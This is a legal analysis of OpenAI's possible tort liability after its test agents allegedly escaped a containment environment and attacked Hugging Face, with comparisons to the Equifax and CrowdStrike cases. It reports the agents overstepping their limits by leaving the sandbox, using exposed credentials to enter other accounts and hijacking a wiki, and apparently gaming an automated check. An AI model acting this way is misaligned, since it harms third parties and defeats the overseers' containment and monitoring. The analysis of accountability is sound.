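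Voss goes too far in describing the paper as "predicting exactly this behavior". The agents in the experiment broke into the targets that the test had set up for them, but by an unintended route. Wang and colleagues did not report any agent that left the test and attacked another organisation. As KQED put it, OpenAI's models "were told to hack" but not "to leave the building". Still, a claimant normally has to show only that harm of the same general kind was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. The paper showed that agents often ignored the limits of their assignment when it was hard, and OpenAI knew that parts of the assignment were very hard. Before the attack, none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

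OpenAI's own account of its test environment may be the most useful document on this point. It lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks that the controls were meant to address, so OpenAI cannot easily claim that it did not foresee this danger.

### The case that it was not

Weil doubted in July that OpenAI had acted unreasonably in relaxing its safeguards, given what the company knew at the time and the expected benefits of testing a less restricted model. Such tests do have benefits, because a developer must know how well its model can hack to decide what protection customers and the public need before release. Reducing refusals for these tests was also standard practice, as the methods of Wang and colleagues confirm.

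Voss reports a common analogy for this defence, that removing the brakes for a crash test does not make the crash a crime. The analogy is fair up to a point, but removing the brakes is reasonable because a crash test takes place behind walls. The less a developer restrains the model itself, the more it relies on the test environment to contain the model. The sensible comparison is between unfiltered tests with and without monitors and a sealed network. The need to measure a model's full ability does not explain why OpenAI chose to test without those safeguards.

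OpenAI's better defence is its claim that it had tested and validated the environment meant to contain the agents, and that they got out by combining unknown flaws in another company's software. After the first takeover of the package server, staff closed the known weakness, cancelled the agents' credentials, restricted what agents could ask the server to do, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. A jury could see that response as careful even though it failed. It could also conclude that a company whose agents had just found one unknown flaw in a server should have expected them to find another, and should have cut the server's connection to the internet.

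The attack surprised at least one independent expert, which helps OpenAI. "The Hugging Face attack surprised me", a post by one of the outside investigators in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". A defence lawyer could ask how OpenAI should have predicted something that surprised a specialist in AI risk. The claimant would reply that outside specialists had not seen the alerts of June and July, and that a jury must judge OpenAI by what it knew or should have known. OpenAI will also warn the jury about hindsight, since alerts look clearer once everyone knows where they led. OpenAI claims that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board or its importance. Even if true, this may not help much, because a reasonably careful company makes sure such information reaches the people who decide whether to restart a test.

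On the published evidence, switching off the filters looks defensible. Restarting on 7 July without monitors, on a server that still had a route to the internet, is much easier to call careless. A jury might disagree with either judgement, and it would hear evidence about cost and internal discussions that is not yet public.

A claimant who cannot get that evidence might try an older doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a court can infer carelessness without knowing who let go of it, because the warehouse owner controlled the barrel and barrels do not normally fall unless somebody was careless. OpenAI controlled the test, but it is too early to say whether agents normally escape only when somebody was careless, so a judge could well refuse to draw the inference.

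### Why later breaches will be easier to prove

Whether a breach was foreseeable depends on when it happened, and an important date is 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted responsibility. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told The Straits Times that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if someone sued it, but that later defendants could not. Proving that someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said. His point does not depend on a court ruling, because developers have now read about an escape from a test environment and cannot say that they had no reason to consider one.

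This change exposes OpenAI the most. A jury would judge the escape that the state alleges took place on 20 September against what OpenAI had learned in July and published in August. The rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence would not protect OpenAI, because the new monitoring requirements and the 30-minute limit came before the September episode. OpenAI wrote them for its own staff, but a claimant could present them as the company's view of reasonable care.

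As more developers adopt monitoring and sealed networks, industry custom will change, and a company that has not kept up will lose one of its main defences, that it followed common practice. The probability of an escape in the formula has also risen for everyone, so precautions that a developer could reasonably have skipped in the spring may now be compulsory.

Claimants may still lose when breaches are more foreseeable, because a developer may take every reasonable precaution and fail to prevent one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.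 Negligence law makes a developer pay only for the risks it should have removed, so unless a court or legislature adopts strict liability, the victims of a careful developer's agents will bear their own losses.

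## Proving cause and loss

A claimant who has proved carelessness must still show that it caused an injury the law will compensate. The developer can argue that the harm would have happened anyway, or that it was too remote from the careless act. Many claims over security breaches fail at a later stage, because the claimant cannot show a compensable loss.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

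California juries decide whether the defendant's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and must answer no if the same harm would have occurred without that carelessness. For example, if a ferry carries no life jackets and a passenger dies of a heart attack on deck, the missing jackets did not cause the death.

A claimant has to apply this test to the particular choice that was careless. OpenAI's normal filters would very probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that does not help a claimant if the jury thinks OpenAI had good reason to switch them off. Removing the shared credential on the package server might have changed nothing, since the agents that reached Hugging Face got out by another route.

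The missing monitors are the best candidate for proving cause, since OpenAI has conceded that its current ones would have raised the alarm in time. Even if its July monitors would have worked as well, an alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June staff got an alert and let the run continue. But it would be risky for OpenAI to argue that its own staff would have ignored another alert, and a court may well assume that careful staff would have responded.

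Other companies' mistakes contributed too. The agents escaped through a flaw in software made by JFrog and entered Hugging Face through flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has blamed engineering mistakes for the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. The article leaves some doubt about whose mistakes he meant, but if he meant his own company's, OpenAI would quote him in its defence.

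In California, a claimant's own carelessness reduces its damages but does not end the claim. If a jury found that Hugging Face had lost $10 million and was 30% to blame, Hugging Face would recover $7 million, and could collect all of it from OpenAI even if JFrog was also at fault. OpenAI would then have to pursue JFrog for a share.

### When somebody else's choice comes in between

Almost every event has many causes, so courts hold a defendant responsible only for the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless. Lawyers call this requirement proximate cause. Defendants often argue that a later act by someone else, such as a hacker, broke the chain of causation. This argument usually fails if the act was one of the dangers the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a locksmith who forgets to lock a shop's door can be liable for a theft that follows.

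The California Supreme Court took this approach in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983). A car left the road and hit a man in a telephone booth. He said the door had jammed when he tried to get out. The defendants argued that they could not have foreseen an allegedly drunk driver. The court thought a jury could disagree, and noted evidence that another car had hit a booth at the same spot less than two years earlier. In a case against OpenAI, the agents' first escapes through the package server would be similar evidence of foreseeability.

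AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing that the agents' independent choice broke the chain of causation, but OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice. It would point out that the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated check that OpenAI's test did not contain. But this strange motive does not make the harm itself unforeseeable.

The defence is stronger when the harm is further removed from the security breach. Suppose criminals steal a poorly protected model and use it six months later to attack a hospital. The hospital could argue that the developer had publicly warned of this misuse. The developer could reply that it was a victim too, and that the criminals would have done the same damage with a model that anyone can download. If the second point is true, the claim fails even if the attack was foreseeable, because the theft made no difference to the hospital.

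### Concrete harm in federal court

Federal courts hear only claimants who have suffered a concrete harm, and the Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 could claim damages over the false flags. The majority compared the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter that its writer never sends.

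The majority also held that a risk of future harm does not by itself justify damages, though it can justify a court order to prevent it. People whose records an intruder has copied but not used therefore find it harder to claim damages, though courts have let some of them sue. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a former employee of the pharmaceutical services company ExecuPharm sue after a ransomware gang had put her data on the dark web. The court treated the danger of identity theft as imminent, and she had already spent time and money protecting herself.

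People whose data was on Hugging Face would find that precedent harder to use. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, so a court would have less reason to expect identity theft. These claimants might prefer a state court, since states set their own rules on who may sue, but a negligence claim there would still require an actual loss.

### Purely financial loss

Negligence law readily compensates people for injury and damaged property, including the money they lose as a result. It is much less likely to compensate people who have only lost money. If a careless crane operator brings down a bridge, the shops on the far side usually cannot claim for lost sales.

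The rule has hindered claims after data breaches. Hackers stole payment card details from the American supermarket chain Schnucks, and banks sued it for the cost of replacing their customers' cards. A federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the claim in 2018. A company that has to replace stolen passwords and access keys suffers a similar loss.

There are exceptions, which vary by state. In California a claimant may recover without a contract if it had a special relationship with the defendant. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court allowed an airport restaurant to sue a builder for taking too long to renovate its premises, even though the county that owned the building had hired the builder. That work was meant to affect the restaurant in particular, whereas OpenAI's test was not meant to affect Hugging Face. Pennsylvania is more generous to claimants. In *Dittman*, the case about employees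 of the hospital group UPMC, the state's Supreme Court allowed claims for purely financial losses because the duty to protect the data did not come from a contract.

Anti-hacking statutes expressly cover clean-up costs, which negligence law may not. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim's loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring its systems, and California's equivalent covers the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But these statutes require proof of intent or knowledge, so a victim who can prove only that the developer was careless may be unable to recover these costs.

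### The value of stolen weights and code

Loss is especially hard to measure when an intruder copies a model, because the owner still has it. Trade-secret law offers several measures, including the owner's lost profits, the thief's gains and a reasonable licence fee. A developer would probably want to claim its training costs, arguing that the thief saved that much.

Courts disagree about whether a company whose trade secrets are misused can recover the development costs that the other company avoided. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld such an award against a Chinese glass maker that had used an American rival's secrets. A year later the federal appeals court in New York threw out a similar $285 million award to the software company TriZetto, because TriZetto still had its secrets and they had not lost their value.

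Those cases were against the companies that used the secrets. If a business partner sues a developer for carelessly letting the partner's code or model leak, the partner has to prove its own loss. Loss is easiest to prove when the model is published, since customers can then use it without paying. If a foreign intelligence service keeps its copy secret, the owner may never lose a sale, however serious the theft is for national security.

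### Contract caps and gross negligence

Contracts between companies usually limit how much either can claim. In 2024 the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management, a trade magazine, that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages, which can leave a claimant with only a "nominal victory in court". Courts in many American states will not enforce a cap if the defendant was grossly negligent. In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take even slight care.

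Delta Air Lines is trying to escape a contractual cap on damages in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company whose faulty update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers in July 2024. Delta says it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights. Michael Carlinsky, a lawyer for CrowdStrike, expects the contract to limit any remaining claims to "single-digit-millions of dollars", according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. If he is right about the cap, proving gross negligence could increase Delta's damages more than fiftyfold.

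On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had first tried the update on a single computer. This allegation supports both gross negligence and causation, because it describes a trivial precaution that would have prevented the outage. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission, so some reports called the order a defeat for Delta.

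The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. The case was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their offers of help. If a jury accepts this, it could reduce the damages, because a claimant cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided.

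A liability cap binds only the parties who agreed to it, so a cap in a contract between Meta and the testing company Irregular would not limit what an outside victim could claim from either company. It might limit what Meta could later recover from Irregular. California's Supreme Court held in 2007 that people generally cannot sign away claims for future gross negligence, which it defined as a "want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. OpenAI repaired the package server and cancelled the agents' credentials before it restarted its tests in July. Those steps were more than scant care, so a claimant would have to argue that restarting without monitors was an extreme departure.

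### Four possible claimants in the July attack

Hugging Face has the best claim. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. But the agents destroyed very little. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, noted that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

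Hugging Face would argue that the agents damaged its property, to avoid the rule on financial loss. In 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim over a former employee's mass emails because the emails had not harmed or slowed its computers. Hugging Face's claim would be for negligence, but the comparison favours it because it had to rebuild some of its machines.

Most of Hugging Face's users lost little or nothing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents opened five customer datasets and that, according to Hugging Face, they affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Other users only had to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, as the company advised. The owner of an opened dataset would need to show that the access caused a loss, such as losing a customer or paying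 to notify people.

Users could also sue Hugging Face, although its terms of service may limit what they can recover. In California, people can claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving loss, when a business's poor security lets an intruder take certain unencrypted personal data. They can bring this claim only against the business that held the data, so it would not help them against OpenAI.

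Passengers affected by the CrowdStrike outage have also had more success suing the airline they dealt with than suing CrowdStrike. A federal judge dismissed their suit against CrowdStrike in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims, and they appealed. In January 2026 another judge let Delta's customers pursue some claims against the airline, as Caulder (2026) reported in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*.

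The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI says they used one account as a relay, stored data in another and only read the contents of the other two. The owner of the relay account might have to pay for computing they did not order, while the owners of the last two may have lost only the hours they spent checking their accounts. OpenAI could argue that whoever left the credentials in public shares the blame. A lawsuit would probably cost the owners more than they could recover.

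Investors in OpenAI would have to claim that the company deceived them, for instance about how closely it supervised its tests. CrowdStrike's shareholders made a similar claim after its shares fell 32% in the 11 days following the outage, erasing $25 billion in market value. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit in January 2026, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). He found two statements about federal security requirements questionable, but no strong sign that anyone had intended to defraud investors. He allowed the shareholders to file an amended complaint.

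Investors in OpenAI would face the same obstacle. They could use the state's allegation that OpenAI promised constant oversight while missing signs of escape, but missing a sign suggests carelessness rather than fraud. They must also show that their shares lost value because the truth came out, which is difficult for anyone who bought privately and has no daily market price as evidence.

### The $100 million request and the sale to Nvidia

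Late in July, Delangue publicly asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, with which Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The request for computing power was not a claim for damages, since Delangue did not ask for cash or link the figure to what the attack had cost.

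He gave practical reasons for not suing. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he told CNN that Hugging Face has about 200 staff and neither the means nor the wish to fight a long case against a leading AI developer. He also said that talks with OpenAI were going well. By then OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to its models for defensive security work. It later gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to outside researchers. Neither company has announced a settlement or a grant of computing power.

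Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia, according to KSL's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $13B*. Delangue said his company had approached Nvidia over the summer because it needed more resources and scale. No public evidence shows that the attack prompted the sale or that the price included compensation for it.

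The sale still makes a lawsuit less likely. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for OpenAI's lease of a data centre in Ohio, so it has little reason to sue over clean-up costs. Hugging Face would also struggle to show that the attack reduced its value, since investors valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023.

A commercial deal can satisfy a victim faster than a court can, but it produces no public finding of fault. It also affects later claims, because courts generally do not let a claimant recover the same loss twice. United Airlines' insurer has made a related argument about the CrowdStrike outage, telling a federal court in Illinois that it owes nothing because others have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

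A deal between OpenAI and Hugging Face would not bind the owners of the five datasets or the four accounts, or stop California's suit. The sale to Nvidia also does not cancel Hugging Face's own claims unless the companies agree to give them up. Victims generally have two years to sue under the federal anti-hacking statute, so Hugging Face could still decide to sue until July 2028.

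## What an internal warning proves

If Hugging Face sues, its lawyers will want to know whether anybody at OpenAI had objected to the missing monitors before July. Apparently two employees had. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times on 29 September 2026 (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*) that the two had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say that OpenAI then added no security measures.

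### How far the account can be trusted

The reporters read the emails but did not publish them, and the employees spoke anonymously because OpenAI had not authorised them to discuss sensitive matters. Outsiders therefore don't know the emails' dates, their exact wording or the names of the executives who answered. No court has examined the emails. The Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the reporters disclosed, and OpenAI could use that to question the newspaper's motives. That objection would matter much less if OpenAI had to produce the emails and they matched the description.

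OpenAI did not deny the exchange in its reply to the Times. In the full report, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and recognises "a need to move faster".

Executives answered the emails, so the headline's word "ignored" is not quite right. Their replies help a claimant more than silence would. A company can say that nobody senior read an unanswered email, but executives who reply have read the warning and chosen how to respond.

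The two employees also said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers dismissed them or acted on them too slowly. The complaint about slowness partly helps OpenAI, because it implies that the company did sometimes act.

### Reports from outside researchers

Hacktron, a security startup, entered OpenAI's private code and some employees' accounts on 25 July while taking part in the company's bug bounty programme. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

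In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a device that an intruder had already compromised. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report sat in the bug bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500. The delay reflects worse on OpenAI than Stuckey's remark to Hacktron, because a jury would care more about how quickly a company fixes a flaw than about how politely it thanks the person who found it.

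Neither report can show what OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July, and neither concerned the tests. A claimant might still offer them as signs that the company ignores warnings, but California's evidence rules generally bar using evidence of bad character to prove that somebody behaved badly on a particular occasion. The reports would be more useful in a case over a later breach through a similar flaw, or in the state's request for a court order, where the judge has to consider how OpenAI handles security now.

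There is a similar problem with dates in an incident earlier in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. If staff knew before July, the incident would be powerful evidence that they could foresee the next attack, but if they found out afterwards, it would bear only on whether OpenAI was open with the public.

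### From notice to recklessness

Suppose a hotel's maintenance worker emails the manager that a fire exit on the third floor has jammed. The manager replies that the repair must wait until the holiday season ends. A month later there is a fire, and guests on that floor cannot get out.

The email first establishes notice, so the hotel cannot say it was unaware of the jammed door. For an ordinary negligence claim, the worker need not have written to the manager, because Section 2332 of California's Civil Code generally treats a company as knowing what its employees know and ought to pass on. An OpenAI engineer's warning to a team leader could therefore count as notice to OpenAI, even if the leader never forwarded it.

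The email also helps to prove foreseeability, since a jammed exit could obviously trap guests, even if nobody could have predicted that particular fire. The danger of unmonitored agents is less obvious, because they might cheat, damage the company's own systems or attack somebody else. If the employees warned of only the first two, OpenAI could argue that the harm to Hugging Face was of a different kind.

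A warning can raise the probability of harm that a careful company would have assumed, and so raise the amount it should have spent on precautions under Judge Hand's formula. The executives' reply also matters, because they reportedly gave the release schedule, not the quality of the tests, as their reason for not doing more about monitoring. A jury may accept delay as a real burden, but it would want to know how long a delay they had in mind, and it would be hard to argue that avoiding a few days' delay justified a serious risk to outsiders.

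Internal warnings can also undermine a company's public statements. If the hotel's website promises that staff check every exit daily, the maintenance email suggests that the promise is false and that the manager knew it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is the more serious fault, because a company must notice a sign to ignore it but can miss one through carelessness. The emails could help the state prove that OpenAI ignored the signs, if it made the assurances after executives had read them. Florida's Attorney General makes a comparable argument in a suit over ChatGPT, alleging that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely telling users that its product was safe.

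The state's other claim, public nuisance, may require proof that OpenAI actually knew of the hazard. A warning that executives answered is direct evidence of knowledge, so it would help the state more than any argument about what OpenAI should have realised. According to Reuters, Bonta has written that OpenAI "disregarded red flags". That phrase could refer to the agents' behaviour in May and June as well as to complaints from staff, but a complaint is easier to use as evidence because it needs no interpretation.

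Finally, a warning can turn carelessness into recklessness, because it shows that somebody knew of the risk and went ahead. But California's anti-hacking statute requires that OpenAI knew its agents were entering other people's computers, and an email about poor monitoring does not show that. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) describes the non-profit LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The emails, which became public on the day LASST sued, support the part about safeguards but do not show that anybody knew about the agents.

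### Punitive damages and section 3294

In California, section 3294 of the Civil Code allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on top of compensation when the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes "despicable conduct" carried on with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, even if the defendant did not want to hurt anybody. The claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for the rest of the case. This means showing that it is highly probable.

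Under the same section, a corporation pays punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a "managing agent" acted with malice, oppression or fraud, authorised or later approved an employee's misconduct, or knowingly employed somebody unfit. A warning that stopped at a team leader may therefore prove negligence but will rarely support punitive damages. In practice, it must have reached somebody at the top or somebody with real power over company policy.

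In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined a managing agent as an employee, whatever their job title, with substantial independent authority whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. The court applied this definition to a manager who ran eight convenience stores with at least 65 employees. OpenAI staff told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. As president, Brockman is an officer. A chief information security officer would probably qualify as a managing agent if they set security policy for the whole company. But nobody has publicly identified Brockman or Stuckey as a recipient of the emails, and the journalist's phrase "top executives" has no legal definition.

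Receiving the warning does not by itself prove that an executive consciously disregarded the danger. California courts ask whether the person knew of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. The employees reportedly worried about judging the models' capabilities and keeping the models secure, and it is unclear whether they mentioned danger to other companies. A claimant could fill that gap with OpenAI's own description of its test environment, which listed uncontrolled outbound network activity among the risks. OpenAI would answer that the executives believed the test environment would contain the models, and that a mistaken belief in one safeguard is not conscious disregard.

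Even a successful claimant might not receive a large sum. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2009 California's Supreme Court cut an award against the drug distributor McKesson to the same amount as the compensation. If Hugging Face proved $2 million in clean-up costs, a court might allow anything from $2 million to $18 million in punitive damages. OpenAI would have to pay these itself, because California does not let companies insure against punitive damages. The two pending California suits seek no damages for loss, so section 3294 will matter only if a victim sues.

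### Strong and weak warnings

How much an employee's complaint proves depends partly on how specific it was. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a case about ChatGPT's effect on a user's mental health, argues that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous because senior safety researchers had warned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That may be evidence of the company's priorities, but an engineer who read it would not know what to repair. The maintenance worker's email about one jammed door is a much better warning because it identifies the fault.

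A specific warning must also concern the gap that led to the harm. After a hacker stole secrets from OpenAI, employee Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from doing the same, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The memo went to the directors, so it would be valuable evidence if a foreign intelligence service later stole a model. It would be nearly useless in a case about AI agents breaking out, because stronger defences against spies might not have closed the agents' route to the internet.

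The company must have had time to act on the warning, but a very old warning may describe a system that it has since replaced. A proposed fix with a price is also useful, because it shows that the precaution was practical and lets a jury compare its cost with the risk. The company's reply shows what it did with the information. A reply that it checked and found the risk covered by another safeguard is a good answer if true, while a refusal that does not mention the risk is a bad one.

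| Test | The OpenAI emails as reported | Strength for a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| How specific was the warning? | Poor monitoring of the newest models during tests, with no particular test or system mentioned | Moderate |
| Did it name the gap that led to the breach? | It named monitoring, which OpenAI admits would now catch such an attack, but not the package server | Fairly strong, if the emails covered the hacking tests |
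| Who received it? | "Top executives", not named | Probably strong |
| How long before the breach? | "Months" | Strong, unless OpenAI changed its monitoring in between |
| What fix did the employees propose, and at what cost? | Not reported | Unknown |
| What was the reply? | Tests had to move quickly to meet release dates | Strong |

OpenAI's best chance of weakening the emails as evidence is the second test. The executives were apparently talking about models that OpenAI was about to release, but most of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model. OpenAI could say that the employees were complaining about a different set of tests. The claimant would reply that monitoring was missing in both places, and that executives who had heard about one gap should have asked where else monitoring was missing.

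The emails also bear on OpenAI's claim that the leaders handling the July server outage did not grasp the importance of the message board. That may be true even if other executives had read the emails, since someone can know that monitoring is inadequate without knowing what it has missed. But if executives had been told that monitoring was inadequate, the leaders' failure to grasp the board's importance looks less like bad luck.

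### The hindsight defence

OpenAI would first answer that large companies receive many warnings. Its employees told the Times that hackers were still reporting open vulnerabilities in September. If its executives received 200 security warnings a year and two of them came before a serious breach, the average warning would carry a 1% chance of one. Those two would be easy to identify after the breach, but a company that stopped work for all 200 could not finish its tests.

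This is a good argument for caution about a single email, and a jury should hear about the other 198. But a company can be expected to sort its warnings, and a warning about a missing control, from staff who know the tests, deserves more attention than most. The signs in May and June then made it more credible, so by the restart on 7 July executives had more evidence than the warning itself. However, the executives who received the emails may not have heard about those signs, which would weaken this reply.

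OpenAI could also argue that its executives considered the risk and accepted it. Companies do this routinely, and the law does not forbid it. The argument is stronger with a record made at the time that estimates the risk, explains why delay would be worse, adds a partial safeguard and sets a date to review the decision. A sentence about the release schedule includes none of these. OpenAI may have better unpublished records, and the full email chain might show a longer discussion than the Times described. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls, partly because jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

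Even a carefully documented decision can be unreasonable if the company has counted only its own costs. OpenAI would gain from an on-time release, but if something went wrong, the organisations its agents might reach would bear much of the loss. A jury could accept a memo in which the company weighed its gain against those organisations' possible losses, and reject one in which it considered only the launch date.

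The most far-reaching objection to using emailed warnings against companies is that people will stop writing them. Employees may phone instead, and lawyers may advise managers to answer in person, so the company will lose the information it most needs. Companies have cited this risk in asking courts for a privilege covering frank internal reviews. A California appeals court refused in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) because only the legislature can create new privileges in California.

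The worry is reasonable, but keeping warnings off paper is also risky for the company, because it loses the record of any sensible response. An employee can still testify about a conversation, and jurors may wonder why nobody wrote anything down. Employees who fear that their managers won't listen also have their own reason to keep a record. SB 53 makes written warnings harder for a large AI developer to avoid. It requires an anonymous internal channel for staff who believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for developers. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. A warning sent that way will usually reach the people whose knowledge counts under section 3294, although an ordinary complaint about a hacking test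 may not qualify for the channel.

### Using the emails in court

The newspaper article would not prove what the emails contained, because it is hearsay. A claimant needs the emails themselves or a witness who wrote or received them. California's shield law largely protects journalists from having to reveal their sources, so the practical route is to demand the emails from OpenAI in discovery. The attorneys general's August letter should have led OpenAI to preserve them.

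The judge would then ask what the claimant wants the emails to prove. If the claimant offers them only to show that executives received a warning, the hearsay rule does not apply, because notice does not depend on whether the warning was correct. Using them to prove that monitoring was inadequate is harder. Federal courts generally admit an employee's statements about matters within the job as evidence against the employer. California's rule is narrower and requires the speaker to have had authority to make such statements for the company. The executives' reply would probably meet that requirement more easily than the employees' complaint.

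This restriction would not matter much in a case against OpenAI, because the claimant could use the company's own reports to prove the lack of monitors and the emails to show what executives knew. OpenAI might still ask the judge to exclude the emails as unfairly prejudicial, or to tell jurors to consider them only as evidence of notice. Judges often give that instruction, though jurors may find it hard to follow after reading a warning that came true.

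## How internal warnings affected earlier cases

No judge has ruled on what OpenAI's internal emails prove, but regulators and courts have dealt with earlier breaches at companies whose staff, auditors or consultants had pointed out weaknesses. Four of the best-documented examples are the credit reporting company Equifax, the bank Capital One, the software company SolarWinds and Microsoft. These cases led to settlements, preliminary rulings and official investigations, but no court decided after a trial that ignoring a warning made the company liable.

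### Equifax

On 9 March 2017 Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 employees about a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites. Anyone responsible for the software had 48 hours to install an update that fixed the flaw. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the email did not reach the employee responsible for the vulnerable part of the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that this employee's manager had received the email but not forwarded it.

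A scan a week later should have caught the mistake, but Equifax had set up the scanner wrongly. The flaw stayed open for more than four months, and hackers took the names and birth dates of about 147 million people. The email proves that Equifax knew about the flaw and had a sensible rule for fixing it, but the company failed to check whether the right person had followed the rule.

An older warning was stronger evidence that the patching process itself was weak. The Senate subcommittee found that Equifax's own auditors had reported more than 8,500 overdue patches in 2015, over 1,000 of them on systems that outsiders could reach. Equifax had not addressed several of the auditors' concerns when the hackers got in, and it had not done a follow-up audit.

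In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most US states. This included at least $300 million for a fund for affected consumers, $175 million for the states and a $100 million civil penalty paid to the bureau. The total could rise to $700 million if claims exhausted the fund. The FTC mainly alleged that Equifax had not taken reasonable steps to protect personal data, so the agency did not need to prove that any executive had received a warning.

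Even so, FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2019) that serious flaws had gone unrepaired for months at a time and that "internal warnings went unheeded". That was her own reading of the allegations. Equifax neither admitted nor denied them under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment*, which put the settlement into effect, and the judge made no finding about warnings.

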